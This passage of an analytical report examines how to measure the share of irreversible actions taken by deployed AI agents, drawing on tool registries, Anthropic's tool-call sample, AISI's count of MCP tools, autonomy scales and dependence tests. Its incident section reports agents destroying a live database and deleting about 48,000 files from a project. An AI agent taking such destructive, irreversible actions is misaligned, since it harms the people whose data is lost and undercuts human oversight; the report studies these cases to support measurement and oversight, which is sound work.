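q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms with p gives q = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.01712 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00712 ÷ 0.89 = 0.8%, which is the true value.

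An error of half a percentage point in the specificity changes the corrected estimate substantially. The formula gives 0.24% if the shop assumes a specificity of 98.5%, less than a third of the true share, and 1.35% if it assumes 99.5%, about 70% above the true share. Uncorrected figures also understate changes. If the true share doubles to 1.6%, the observed share rises only from 1.7% to 2.4%.

The formula assumes that the error rates stay the same, which is doubtful if each label applies to a whole tool. One wrong label on a heavily used tool repeats the same mistake in thousands of calls, so a shop that hardly uses that tool would have quite different error rates.

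AI models that label calls may lean towards false alarms. Owiredu-Ashley had three models grade 188 runs and compared their grades with those a program had assigned using fixed rules. The models matched the program in 86% to 97% of runs, and on average all three graded too high, though one only barely. The sample was chosen so that half the runs contained a harmful or attempted harmful action. The same tendency would distort the share more in an ordinary log, where harmless calls far outnumber the rest.

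### Two comparisons of labels

Nobody has measured the error rates of reversibility labels in real deployments. Waghmare and Sufi come closest, with two comparisons between their registry and other labels for the same tools.

In one of them, Sufi rated 148 tools, and 75 of his ratings matched the registry. He rated 67 tools as harder to recover from than the registry did, and six as easier. This match rate of about 51% doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, because neither set of ratings is known to be correct. Both could contain the same mistakes, and the comparison doesn't show which is wrong when they differ. The registry was a draft that the researchers had written with AI help, and for 139 of the tools, Sufi was approving ratings that an AI had proposed, mostly in batches.

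The sample also overrepresented classes with low agreement. It included every tool in R1 and R2, where only six of the 47 ratings matched, but just 34 of the 333 tools in R0, where 28 matched. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the match rate to about 74%. Sufi put 65 of the 148 sampled tools in R4, while the registry had 34 there, and this difference is more worrying for a count of irreversible actions.

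The other comparison used the hints that developers attach to MCP tools. Waghmare and Sufi converted these into classes with a fixed rule. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that deals with the outside world became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if the hints marked them as destructive and R1 otherwise. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

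The 75% figure measures agreement with the draft registry, which is again the only reference, so it doesn't show how accurate the hints are. The rule never produces R2, so it was bound to disagree on all 13 of the registry's R2 tools. The rule put 154 tools in R4 and the registry put 98 there, with 73 in common. If an organisation used all 481 tools, switching from the registry's labels to the hints would raise its irreversible share of tools from 20% to 32%, without any change in what its agents could do.

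## What has been measured in deployed agents

Labels on a list of tools don't show how often agents use each tool. Anthropic was better placed to measure this because its customers' agents send their requests to Claude, and each request includes the conversation that led up to a tool call. For its February 2026 study, the company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other organisations' software uses to access Claude, and had Claude label the calls.

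### Eight thousand irreversible calls

Claude judged each call in its context, including the developer's instructions to the agent and the conversation so far.

| Label | Share of calls | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% | 799,000 |
| A human appears to be involved in some way | 73% | 729,000 |
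| The action appears to be irreversible | 0.8% | 8,000 |

The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. This fits Waghmare and Sufi's rule for messages, but Zhai and colleagues would call the email compensable. The study's precise definitions are in a separate appendix, and this one example doesn't settle harder cases. If the conversation never mentions a backup, for instance, Claude can only guess whether a deletion is reversible. Anthropic acknowledges that the labels on risk, autonomy and human involvement reflect what Claude can infer from the context, and the same must be true of reversibility.

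With almost a million calls, sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points either way, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from Claude's labels. Claude can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.8% of the reversible calls, because a higher error rate would have produced more flags than the study found, but the number of flags doesn't limit how many irreversible calls it could have missed. The true share of irreversible calls would be 1.6% if Claude missed half of them and raised no false alarms, or 0.4% if it found them all but half of its flags were wrong. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy constraints kept its researchers from reading customers' calls.

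Claude also rated the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 1.7, trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2, and retrieving and displaying patients' medical records scored 4.4. Nobody can recall a reminder once it has arrived, yet reminders scored lower than retrieving records, which changes nothing unless a record is shown to the wrong person, an irreversible disclosure. Anthropic says the scores are only rough comparisons, but they suggest that a count of irreversible actions would include many actions that hardly matter and leave out some important ones.

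### How many had a person's approval

The study doesn't report how many of the irreversible calls had a person's approval, and the number can't be calculated from its three percentages. About 270,000 calls in the sample had no apparent human involvement, and these could include anywhere from none to all of the 8,000 irreversible calls.

The 80% doesn't narrow this down because it describes agents, not individual actions. Suppose the shop makes its agent ask before issuing refunds but lets it send emails freely. Because the agent has a safeguard, all its calls count towards the 80%, including the emails that nobody checks.

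The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked some of the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. This can happen when a conversation includes a person's message that the agent is only analysing or moderating. In a footnote, the study gives 80% as an upper bound on the share of calls with direct human oversight, but that figure includes agents whose only safeguard may be restricted permissions, so 73% is a tighter upper bound.

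There could also be errors in the other direction for particular customers. If the shop's own software holds each email until a clerk releases it, Anthropic sees the agent's request to send the email but may not see the clerk's check, so the agent appears to have acted alone.

People seem to be less involved in harder work. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who let Claude Code act without approval more often, may also set it harder tasks. People may oversee irreversible actions less than the average call if those actions are more common in complex work, or more if developers specifically require approval for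 them.

Anthropic could settle much of this by using its existing labels to report human involvement separately for reversible and irreversible calls. The result would still overstate approval, because Claude sometimes labels a human as involved when none was, and because a person can be involved in a conversation without approving an email.

### What a sample of calls represents

Anthropic sampled calls, not agents or customers, so agents that make many calls affect the result more. Suppose a coding agent edits files 196 times without doing anything irreversible, while the shop's agent handles a double charge in four calls, one of them an irreversible email. Only one of their 200 calls, or 0.5%, is irreversible, but half of the agents took an irreversible action, and the average of their individual shares is 12.5%. The 0.5% is the right figure for what a typical API call does, but it would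 badly mislead someone interested in typical deployments.

Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, and no other field had more than a few percent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* somewhat overstates this concentration, since slightly more than half of the calls fell outside software. The concentration can't by itself explain why the irreversible share is so low. Even if every irreversible call had come from outside software, the share there would still have been under 1.6%.

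Some of the calls came from tests. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades that Claude orders take place, and it believes that many apparent thefts of data are evaluations. Removing the tests could change the irreversible share considerably. For example, if 10% of the calls came from tests and 4% of those were irreversible, tests would account for half of the irreversible calls, and the share in real use would be only about 0.4%. The share in real use could also be higher than the measured one, if developers mostly test their agents on harmless tasks.

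The researchers could not link a customer's API calls into sessions, so the 8,000 irreversible calls might come from 8,000 different jobs or from 80 newsletters with 100 recipients each. They could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but people use it overwhelmingly for software engineering and use the API for a much wider range of tasks.

For privacy, Anthropic's system also leaves out groups of similar calls if they contain too few calls or come from too few customers. The published examples therefore miss unusual uses, which may include some of the most consequential. The exclusion probably has less effect on the 0.8% figure, which can be calculated without grouping calls, but the study isn't explicit about whether the exclusion applies to it.

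The sample covers only Claude, and only late 2025 to early 2026. Agents built on other companies' models may behave differently, and so may Claude's customers by now. Anthropic said it planned to extend the analysis over time. In a later report, it examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026, to study whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Because that report covers only interactive use of one product, it can't show whether the API study's 0.8% has risen or fallen.

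### AISI's count of tools

Researchers outside the AI companies usually can't see tool calls, but they can see the tools that developers publish. Merlin Stein's 2026 study for AISI collected these tools, starting with 73,338 possible MCP servers, mainly from GitHub. Removing duplicates, servers with no GitHub stars, and entries that weren't MCP servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action. As a check, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with it 81% of the time. This is a better check than Anthropic could make on its customers' calls, because anyone can read the description of a public tool.

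Action tools are a minority of what developers publish but a majority of what they download.

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share weighted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools' share of tool downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. AISI attributes the increase mainly to tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

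The weighting behind these percentages is crude. Download figures exist for only 3,854 of the servers, which together contain 42,498 tools. The figures count downloads of whole servers, so AISI treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a browser server has five tools that read pages and 15 that click, type or submit forms. A developer who downloads it only to read the news adds five uses of perception tools and 15 uses of action tools. A few popular servers with many action tools could therefore greatly raise the share of action tools, regardless of how people use those servers.

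Download counts also don't measure how often agents call a tool, since an agent might call it a thousand times after one download, or never. Developers who set up a fresh virtual machine for each job may download the same server every time, while servers that run remotely need no download. The figures also leave out the connectors built into Claude's applications. AISI warns that downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, not which they routinely use. It compared downloads with use counts from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found that IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of uses. This gives some support to the download figures on which fields agents work in, but it doesn't test whether action tools make up 65% of calls.

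The figures for payments need the same caution. The paper reports that the number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but the institute's own article about the study gives 46 in January 2025 and more than 1,200 in January 2026. The extra month accounts for most of the difference between the final figures, since the paper's figures imply average growth of about 31% a month, which would bring 1,200 to about 1,570. The extra month doesn't explain the small difference between the starting figures, or why the article has the share of action tools rising from 24% instead of 27%. The article may have used an earlier version of the data.

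The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold in that time, while the number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold. Payment servers therefore seem to have grown roughly in line with public tools overall, though comparing servers with tools is only approximate. The article reports a concentration in cryptocurrency tools, whose payments are among the hardest to recover. The figures don't show how many payments agents made.

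They also don't show how many of the action tools make changes that nobody can undo. File edits are usually easy to reverse, but a tool that clicks on web pages is harder to label, because a click can open a menu or buy a plane ticket. Such general-purpose tools, together with others that reach open environments such as the web, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. AISI says that its method can't meaningfully track what agents do with them, and suggests that future work might distinguish actions by whether they can be reversed.

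### Why 65% and 0.8% do not conflict

AISI's 65% and Anthropic's 0.8% can both be accurate because the first is the share of tools in use that change things, while the second is the share of calls that have a permanent effect. The shop's agent can produce a similar gap by itself. On the Tuesday when it had to check more records, each of its jobs consisted of 17 lookups, a refund, an email and a deletion. Three of these four kinds of action change something, but only the email, one action in 20, was irreversible.

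| What the shop counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools among all its tools | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Calls to action tools in one job | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Irreversible calls in one job | 1 of 20 | 5% |

The percentage falls once because agents read more often than they act, and again because most of the actions are reversible. In general, if only action tools have irreversible effects, then

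irreversible share of calls = share of calls that go to action tools × share of those calls that are irreversible.

If 65% of the calls in Anthropic's sample went to action tools, which is unrealistic, about 1.2% of those action-tool calls would be irreversible. If only 10% did, the figure would be 8%. Both give an irreversible share of 0.8% across all calls. Neither study measured the share of calls that went to action tools, so the published figures don't show which is closer to the truth. The formula also leaves out perception tools that disclose information, as a web request can.

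The studies cover different agents as well. AISI's covers public MCP tools, whichever model calls them, while Anthropic's covers calls by Claude, including calls to private tools that customers built. A company that gives its Claude agent a private tool for sending invoices would appear only in Anthropic's data, and a developer who downloads a browser server for another company's model would appear only in AISI's.

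AISI's figures show a trend over 16 months, while Anthropic's describe a single period. Together they don't establish that the irreversible share is rising too, because the share of action tools can rise without it. If the shop adds a tool that creates internal calendar entries, which its staff can easily delete, action tools go from three of its four tools to four of five. The number of irreversible actions stays the same, and the irreversible share of calls falls slightly whenever the agent uses the new tool.

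### What reported accidents add

Incident reports add details that these percentages leave out, such as what went wrong and whether anyone recovered the data. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had confused a live database with a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. An action takes the label of its least recoverable effect, so the deletion would count as irreversible even if the backups had contained nearly everything. A count would also treat it the same as a deletion with no backup, although the developer would lose more data in that case.

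*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a similar kind of failure, in which an agent misunderstands the situation, keeps acting on that misunderstanding, and carries the error into later steps without the user noticing. A label on the final call shows the damage but not the earlier step where the agent went wrong.

In September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim came from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is weaker evidence than an account confirmed by a company. If the numbers are right, the agent deleted about 468 files a second, far too fast to have requested each deletion separately. The loss would therefore probably add only one or a handful to a count of irreversible actions, or nothing if the developer had another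 copy.

According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the problem lay in junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear inside another. A program that deletes a folder and follows the junctions inside it can erase files stored elsewhere. The command may name only a temporary folder that nobody needs, so a clerk or an AI model reading only the command could reasonably label it harmless.

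Early news reports can be wrong about whether damage is permanent. Live Science reported that PocketOS had lost its live database and its backups, but the hosting company later recovered the data. Anyone counting irreversible deletions from news reports would have to check each case again weeks later, and many cases never get a follow-up article.

Even accurate reports don't give a rate. Three reported deletions could come from a thousand risky operations or a billion, because no one reports the deletions that went as planned. The reports do show that such accidents happen. AISI's paper cites earlier incidents in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patients' records, and says these happened because the agents had tools for irreversible actions. The agents couldn't have caused these incidents without the tools, but the reports don't show how many other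 agents had the same tools and never caused an accident.

Reporters also have good reason to cover a deleted database rather than a misleading message, although messages may add far more to a count. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* mentions a bot running GPT-3, an early large language model, that posted answers on Reddit for a week before anyone realised it wasn't human. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rule, each comment was a separate irreversible action, whereas deleting a company's entire database can take a single call.

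If organisations reported accidents better and also disclosed how many actions their agents took, researchers could estimate how often agents cause harm. They still couldn't calculate the share of actions that are irreversible, because accident reports leave out irreversible actions that cause no harm. If the shop's agent sends 100 emails in a day and one goes to the wrong customer, an accident register would include only that one, although all 100 count as irreversible actions.

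## Whether the count shows how deeply an agent is integrated

All 100 emails that the shop's agent sends in a day count as irreversible. Whether this count shows how deeply the shop has integrated the agent depends on what "deeply" means. It could refer to authority (what the agent may change), dependence (what would stop without it) or residue (what remains after the shop withdraws it).

### Authority, dependence and residue

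An agent's authority depends partly on its tools and partly on its autonomy, meaning how far it can act without involving a person. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) illustrate the difference with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may do a huge number of sums unsupervised, so it has a lot of autonomy but can do little with it. Another agent might have dozens of tools but ask its user before each step. To take an irreversible action by itself, an agent needs both a tool with permanent effects and the freedom to use it unchecked.

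*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) explains dependence using a 1962 theory by the sociologist Richard Emerson. In this theory, one party depends more on another if it needs something the other controls, and less if it can get it elsewhere. A shop that keeps two clerks who can still handle refunds depends less on its agent than a shop that has dismissed its clerks, even if both agents issue the same refunds.

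*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses the same problem in fields such as finance and medicine. An organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off but find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. The paper's question is therefore whether the delegation is reversible in practice, which is separate from whether the agent's actions are reversible. The shop might be able to undo everything its agent does and still be unable to manage without it. It might also be able to replace the agent within an hour, even if it can't recall any of the emails the agent has sent.

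Residue includes payments and messages, as well as code that other people have built on and skills that staff have lost while the agent did the work.

### The argument for the count

The case for reading the count as a measure of integration has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisations let an agent act irreversibly only where they rely on it.
2. Irreversible actions have effects that outlast the agent.
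3. Therefore, a rising count shows that the agent is becoming more deeply integrated.

The claim about reliance is most convincing when the organisation has a lot to lose. Suppose a clerk's check costs the shop b per action and would catch any mistake. The shop expects the agent to make a mistake in a fraction e of cases, and each mistake costs L. Skipping the check saves money only if b > e × L, or

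e < b ÷ L.

If checking a refund costs €0.50 and a mistaken refund loses €100 for good, the shop should skip the check only if it expects fewer than one mistake in 200 refunds. If it can recover a mistaken refund with €5 of effort, it can skip the check as long as it expects fewer than one mistake in ten. So a shop that lets its agent issue irreversible refunds unchecked is showing much more confidence in the agent than a shop that does the same with recoverable refunds.

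The same formula shows where the inference fails. A mistake in an automatic thank-you note might cost the shop €0.10, so checking each note for €0.50 would waste money even if every note contained a mistake. The note is as irreversible as the refund, but letting the agent send it is almost no evidence of the shop's confidence. How informative the permission is depends on the size of the possible loss, which an unweighted count leaves out.

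The formula also assumes that the organisation chose to take the risk. PocketOS never made that choice, so the deletion of its database reflected an oversight rather than reliance on the agent.

Relying on an agent can mean trusting it to do a job properly or being unable to do the job without it, and even a deliberate choice shows only trust. A shop may trust a newsletter program that it could replace tomorrow, while a hospital may be unable to get through its scans without a system whose results its doctors still check every time. The calculation with the clerk's check concerns trust, so it supports a conclusion about authority but not about dependence.

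Irreversible actions have lasting effects almost by definition, but more of them doesn't necessarily mean deeper integration. If a shop's customers double, its agent will send about twice as many emails while doing the same job. The measure also assumes that reversible actions have few lasting effects, which is often untrue when other people build on the agent's work.

The argument works in a narrower setting. Suppose the shop keeps the same backups and labels, and handles 100 double charges every day. In January the agent only drafts emails and refunds. In February it starts sending the emails itself, and in March it also starts issuing refunds that the shop can't recover. The number of irreversible actions it takes alone goes from 0 to 100 to 200 a day, and each increase reflects a real extension of its authority. To interpret a rising count as growing authority, an organisation has to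 show that its volume of work, its means of recovery and its labels haven't changed.

### Trust grows, but mostly in reversible work

The best evidence on how people extend an agent's authority comes from Claude Code, where users approve each action by default. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

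Interruptions also became more common with experience. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between when Claude starts and when it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction.

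This change in supervision suits work that people can undo. If Claude edits the wrong file, the user can interrupt to prevent further edits and reverse that one, but interrupting an agent after it has emailed the wrong customer is too late. A sensible user would therefore stop approving file edits individually long before she did the same for emails, and her rate of automatic approval could double without adding any irreversible actions. Of the reasons people had for interrupting, 7% were that they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. Some users may be keeping the consequential step for themselves, but this is weak evidence because the category also includes testing.

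The Claude Code figures show growing trust, but they come from different data than Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible actions, so they don't show whether irreversible actions increased too.

They may also overstate how much any one person's trust grew. Anthropic published the data on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. The comparison is therefore partly between beginners and unusually heavy users. Some of the rise may come from people changing a default setting that never suited them.

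Between August and December, the average number of interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interruptions among the public rose, but that figure is per turn and covers different people, so the two findings don't conflict.

Product design also affects such figures. Cursor, which makes the coding tool PocketOS was using, offers a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews doubtful actions. Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. If an organisation switched to this mode, its staff could approve far fewer actions without trusting the agent any more than before.

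### A diagnostic system, a bulk mailer and a coding agent

Three invented cases show how far authority, dependence and residue can come apart.

| | Diagnostic system | Bulk mailer | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | 0 | 50,000 a week | 0 in six months |
| Authority | Reads scans | Emails every customer | Edits the shop's software |
| Dependence | 150 scans a day wait without it | Another program takes over in an hour | The software keeps running |
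| Residue | Possibly weaker skills among doctors | Messages, most of them soon forgotten | 900 edits that other work rests on |

A diagnostic system reads 400 scans a day for a hospital and lists suspected problems for the radiologists, who make every decision. It makes ten tool calls per scan, all of which only read data, so none of its 4,000 daily calls counts as irreversible. But the hospital has reduced its staff over the years, and without the system its radiologists could get through only 250 scans a day. After five days without it, 750 patients would be waiting.

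A defender of the count could credit the system with irreversible actions that doctors take, but this would not show how deeply the system is integrated. If 20 of the day's scans led to surgery, the hospital could record 20 actions that the system influenced. But the surgeons also relied on blood tests and on the scanner, so the same rule would credit those with the 20 operations too. The number of operations also doesn't measure the queue that would form without the system. The defender might do better to limit the count to agents that act. That limit is reasonable, but it excludes some of the systems that organisations would find hardest to give up.

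Read-only systems can also have effects that remain when they aren't in use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of software that helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, and compared those from the three months before their clinics introduced it with those from the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have lost some of their skill, but the comparison wasn't randomised, and a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

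A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of similar software. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations beforehand, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the before and after figures were about the same. Experienced doctors' figures barely changed. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the removal, so that group's result is imprecise, but the figures for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a fall as steep as the Polish one. The two teams counted different growths in different countries, which may partly explain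 why their results differ. Software of this kind takes no irreversible actions, so the count would be zero whether or not the doctors lost skill.

For the bulk mailer, the count has the opposite problem and greatly overstates how much the shop depends on the agent. The mailer sends a newsletter to 50,000 customers each week, so practically 100% of its actions are irreversible, and it takes about 70 times as many irreversible actions as the shop's customer-service agent. Yet anyone with the address list and the text could send the newsletter with another program. The count does correctly reflect the mailer's authority to write to every customer and the fact that its messages remain after the shop cancels it.

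A defender of the measure could reasonably propose counting decisions instead of messages. The mailer carries out one decision a week, while the customer-service agent decides separately what to write to each of 100 customers a day. Someone would have to define a decision, and 100 near-identical emails about a delay would presumably count as one. But the number of decisions still doesn't show how easily the shop could replace the mailer. As *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* points out, switching providers is harder when users can't take their accumulated history with them. If the mailer had spent years learning when each customer reads her email, and only its supplier held that record, the shop would find it harder to leave, even though the newsletter would still count as one decision or 50,000 messages.

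The coding agent makes 3,000 edits to the shop's software over six months. The shop saves every version, so it can undo each edit when the agent makes it, and the count stays at zero. Meanwhile, the shop's programmers build their own changes on 900 of these edits. Removing those 900 would now break or erase the programmers' work, as rolling back old changes often does. The shop can cancel the agent at any time and the software will keep running, so it may depend on the agent very little even though it can't get rid of what the agent wrote.

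The defender can reply that the shop should revise its labels each month by checking which of the agent's past edits it can still remove without damaging later work, and counting the rest as irreversible. The total would rise from 0 to 900 and would measure residue quite well. But the total would rise because of what the programmers did after the agent acted, and the shop could no longer get it from a log of tool calls. The shop would have to examine the software to see which parts use which.

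Such residue is probably spreading among the tools that agents use. AISI detected AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers published in January 2025 and in 62% of those published in February 2026. Agents increasingly work through tools that other agents helped write, and a count of irreversible actions would exclude nearly all of that.

### Autonomy levels and agent profiles

Published schemes for describing agents also mostly concern authority. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy according to the role left to the user. The right-hand column shows how these levels apply to the shop.

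| Level | User's role | Who handles the customer's email |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The clerk writes it and asks the agent for help when she wants it |
| L2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the work, and she can take over |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her advice |
| L4 | Approver | The agent prepares it and she signs it off |
| L5 | Observer | The agent sends it, and she can only watch or switch the agent off |

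The customer gets one irreversible email at every level, so the total number of emails doesn't indicate the level. Counting only the emails that the agent sends unchecked distinguishes L5 from L4, though the difference may be slight in practice. Feng and colleagues similarly consider an agent that earns money by itself about as risky as one that needs only a simple approval to do so.

Autonomy levels don't measure dependence any better than the count does. The bulk mailer could run at L5, while the hospital's radiologists use their diagnostic system much as an operator would at L1, yet the mailer is easier to replace. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that people already risk relying too much on AI at level 1 of an older scale by Morris and colleagues, the lowest level that involves AI. Autonomy levels are more useful for deciding how to supervise an agent. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification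 Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' scale for this purpose, with stricter controls at higher levels.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) profiles agents by scoring their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and range of tasks. Efficacy, the score closest to a count of irreversible actions, runs from E.0 to E.5 and depends on how much an agent can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. A Waymo self-driving car gets E.4, partly because its actions are hard or impossible to reverse.

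The hospital's system is hard to place on this scale. Any agent that can only observe gets E.0, which would match the system's count of zero. But ChatGPT-3.5, which could act only by answering people, gets E.2 because its answers may influence what they do. A system that tells doctors where to look for cancer should surely get E.2 too. If so, the profile includes an influence that the count omits, although it still doesn't show whether the hospital could function without the system.

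In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that speed, scale or reversibility could be added to their efficacy score. A count of irreversible actions would fit well there, since it describes one aspect of what an agent can do to the world. Their scheme would still need a separate score for how much the world has come to depend on the agent.

### Switching the agent off for a day

The most direct way to measure dependence is to switch the agent off and see what stops. An organisation could list the tasks the agent normally does in a day and record which ones people finish by hand, which have to wait, which nobody does, and how many extra hours the staff work. In the invented cases, the hospital would have 150 scans waiting, the mailer's newsletter would go out an hour late, and nothing would break that day without the coding agent. Ranking the agents this way gives quite a different order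 from ranking them by the count.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study of people instead of an organisation. The researchers asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Some tasks took longer, and an English instructor rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Participants postponed other tasks until the study ended, gave some up, or accepted a lower standard. One student, for example, stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. A record of finished tasks alone would have missed this drop in quality.

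The study also shows how such a test can mislead. The researchers chose people who scored high on a questionnaire about dependence, so the results don't describe typical workers. One participant said she wouldn't have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she didn't think she could do it without ChatGPT. An organisation that picks a quiet day for its test will likewise underestimate its dependence. A one-day test also misses monthly jobs such as payroll, and it can't distinguish a task that can easily wait until tomorrow from one that nobody remembers how to do.

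A larger test happened by accident when Italy banned ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. Researchers compared programmers' work on GitHub before, during and after the ban. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change in the productivity of experienced programmers, who were only slightly slower at simple tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compares programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, reports that knowledge-sharing activity rose by 9.6% once access returned. People had used the chatbot for a few months at most, so these results are a poor guide to what would happen if a company lost its agents now. But they show that popular tools aren't always hard to do without. Anthropic's later figure of 20 hours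 a week for the average Claude Code user therefore doesn't show what would happen if those users lost the tool.

A hospital can't responsibly switch off a diagnostic system just to see who is left waiting, but it could run the test at one site with extra staff on hand, or record carefully what happens when the system fails on its own. It could also reduce its dependence on the system beforehand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsed changeover procedures. These measures would improve the result of a switch-off test, but the count of irreversible actions would stay at zero.

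Residue needs to be measured separately. For the coding agent, the shop could track how many past edits other work now depends on. For skills, it could follow the Norwegian trial and have staff do a sample of work unaided before they start using an agent and at intervals afterwards.

Financial firms in the European Union already have to record something close to their dependence on computing services. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to keep a register of the services they buy from outside suppliers or from other companies in their group, and to assess the risk of relying too heavily on particular suppliers for critical functions. According to Legiscope, a compliance company, a firm has to judge how easily it could replace each supplier, considering the alternatives, the time a change would take and the disruption it might cause. An agent that only reads data could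 therefore rank among a bank's most critical services. But the entries are the firm's own estimates, and a bank that has never worked a day without its agent may not know how accurate they are.

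## Measuring the share before release

A bank can't know how much it will depend on an agent until it has used it, but it may want to estimate beforehand how often the agent will act irreversibly. The easiest way is to read the agent's code and tool definitions without running the agent. The most realistic way is to let the agent serve a few real customers while someone checks its irreversible calls.

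### Reading the tools and the code

The registry that Waghmare and Sufi compiled shows how much a reader can learn from tools alone.

| Class | Tools | Share of the registry |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that have some effect, 57% are in the irreversible class and 24% are restorable or compensable. These shares partly reflect the labelling method, which gives each tool the class of the broadest effect it could have. A database tool that accepts any command is therefore in R4 even if agents mostly use it for searches. Extra rules lower the class when a call's arguments show a narrower use, but there are no arguments to check until an agent makes a call. The 21.5% is therefore the share of tools that could act irreversibly,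 regardless of how often agents use them.

If none of an agent's tools can act irreversibly, and the tools are labeled correctly, the tool list is enough to show that the agent's irreversible share will be zero.

The code around the model contains further clues, such as whether the agent must ask before acting. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues looked for these clues in ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents. Three researchers rated each application on five attributes. The last column gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

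| Attribute | Setting with the most autonomy | Applications with that setting | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Can reach the internet and the computer it runs on | 7 | 0.60 |
| Human in the loop | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Orchestration | No limit on how long agents interact | 3 | 0.67 |
| Observability | Keeps no logs | 0 | 0.47 |

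The researchers agreed least about actions, which matter most for the count. Developers can add their own tools to AutoGen or combine it with other frameworks, so no single setting shows everything an application can do. The kappa of 0.30 may overstate the disagreement, because kappa tends to be low when most items belong in the same category, as they do here.

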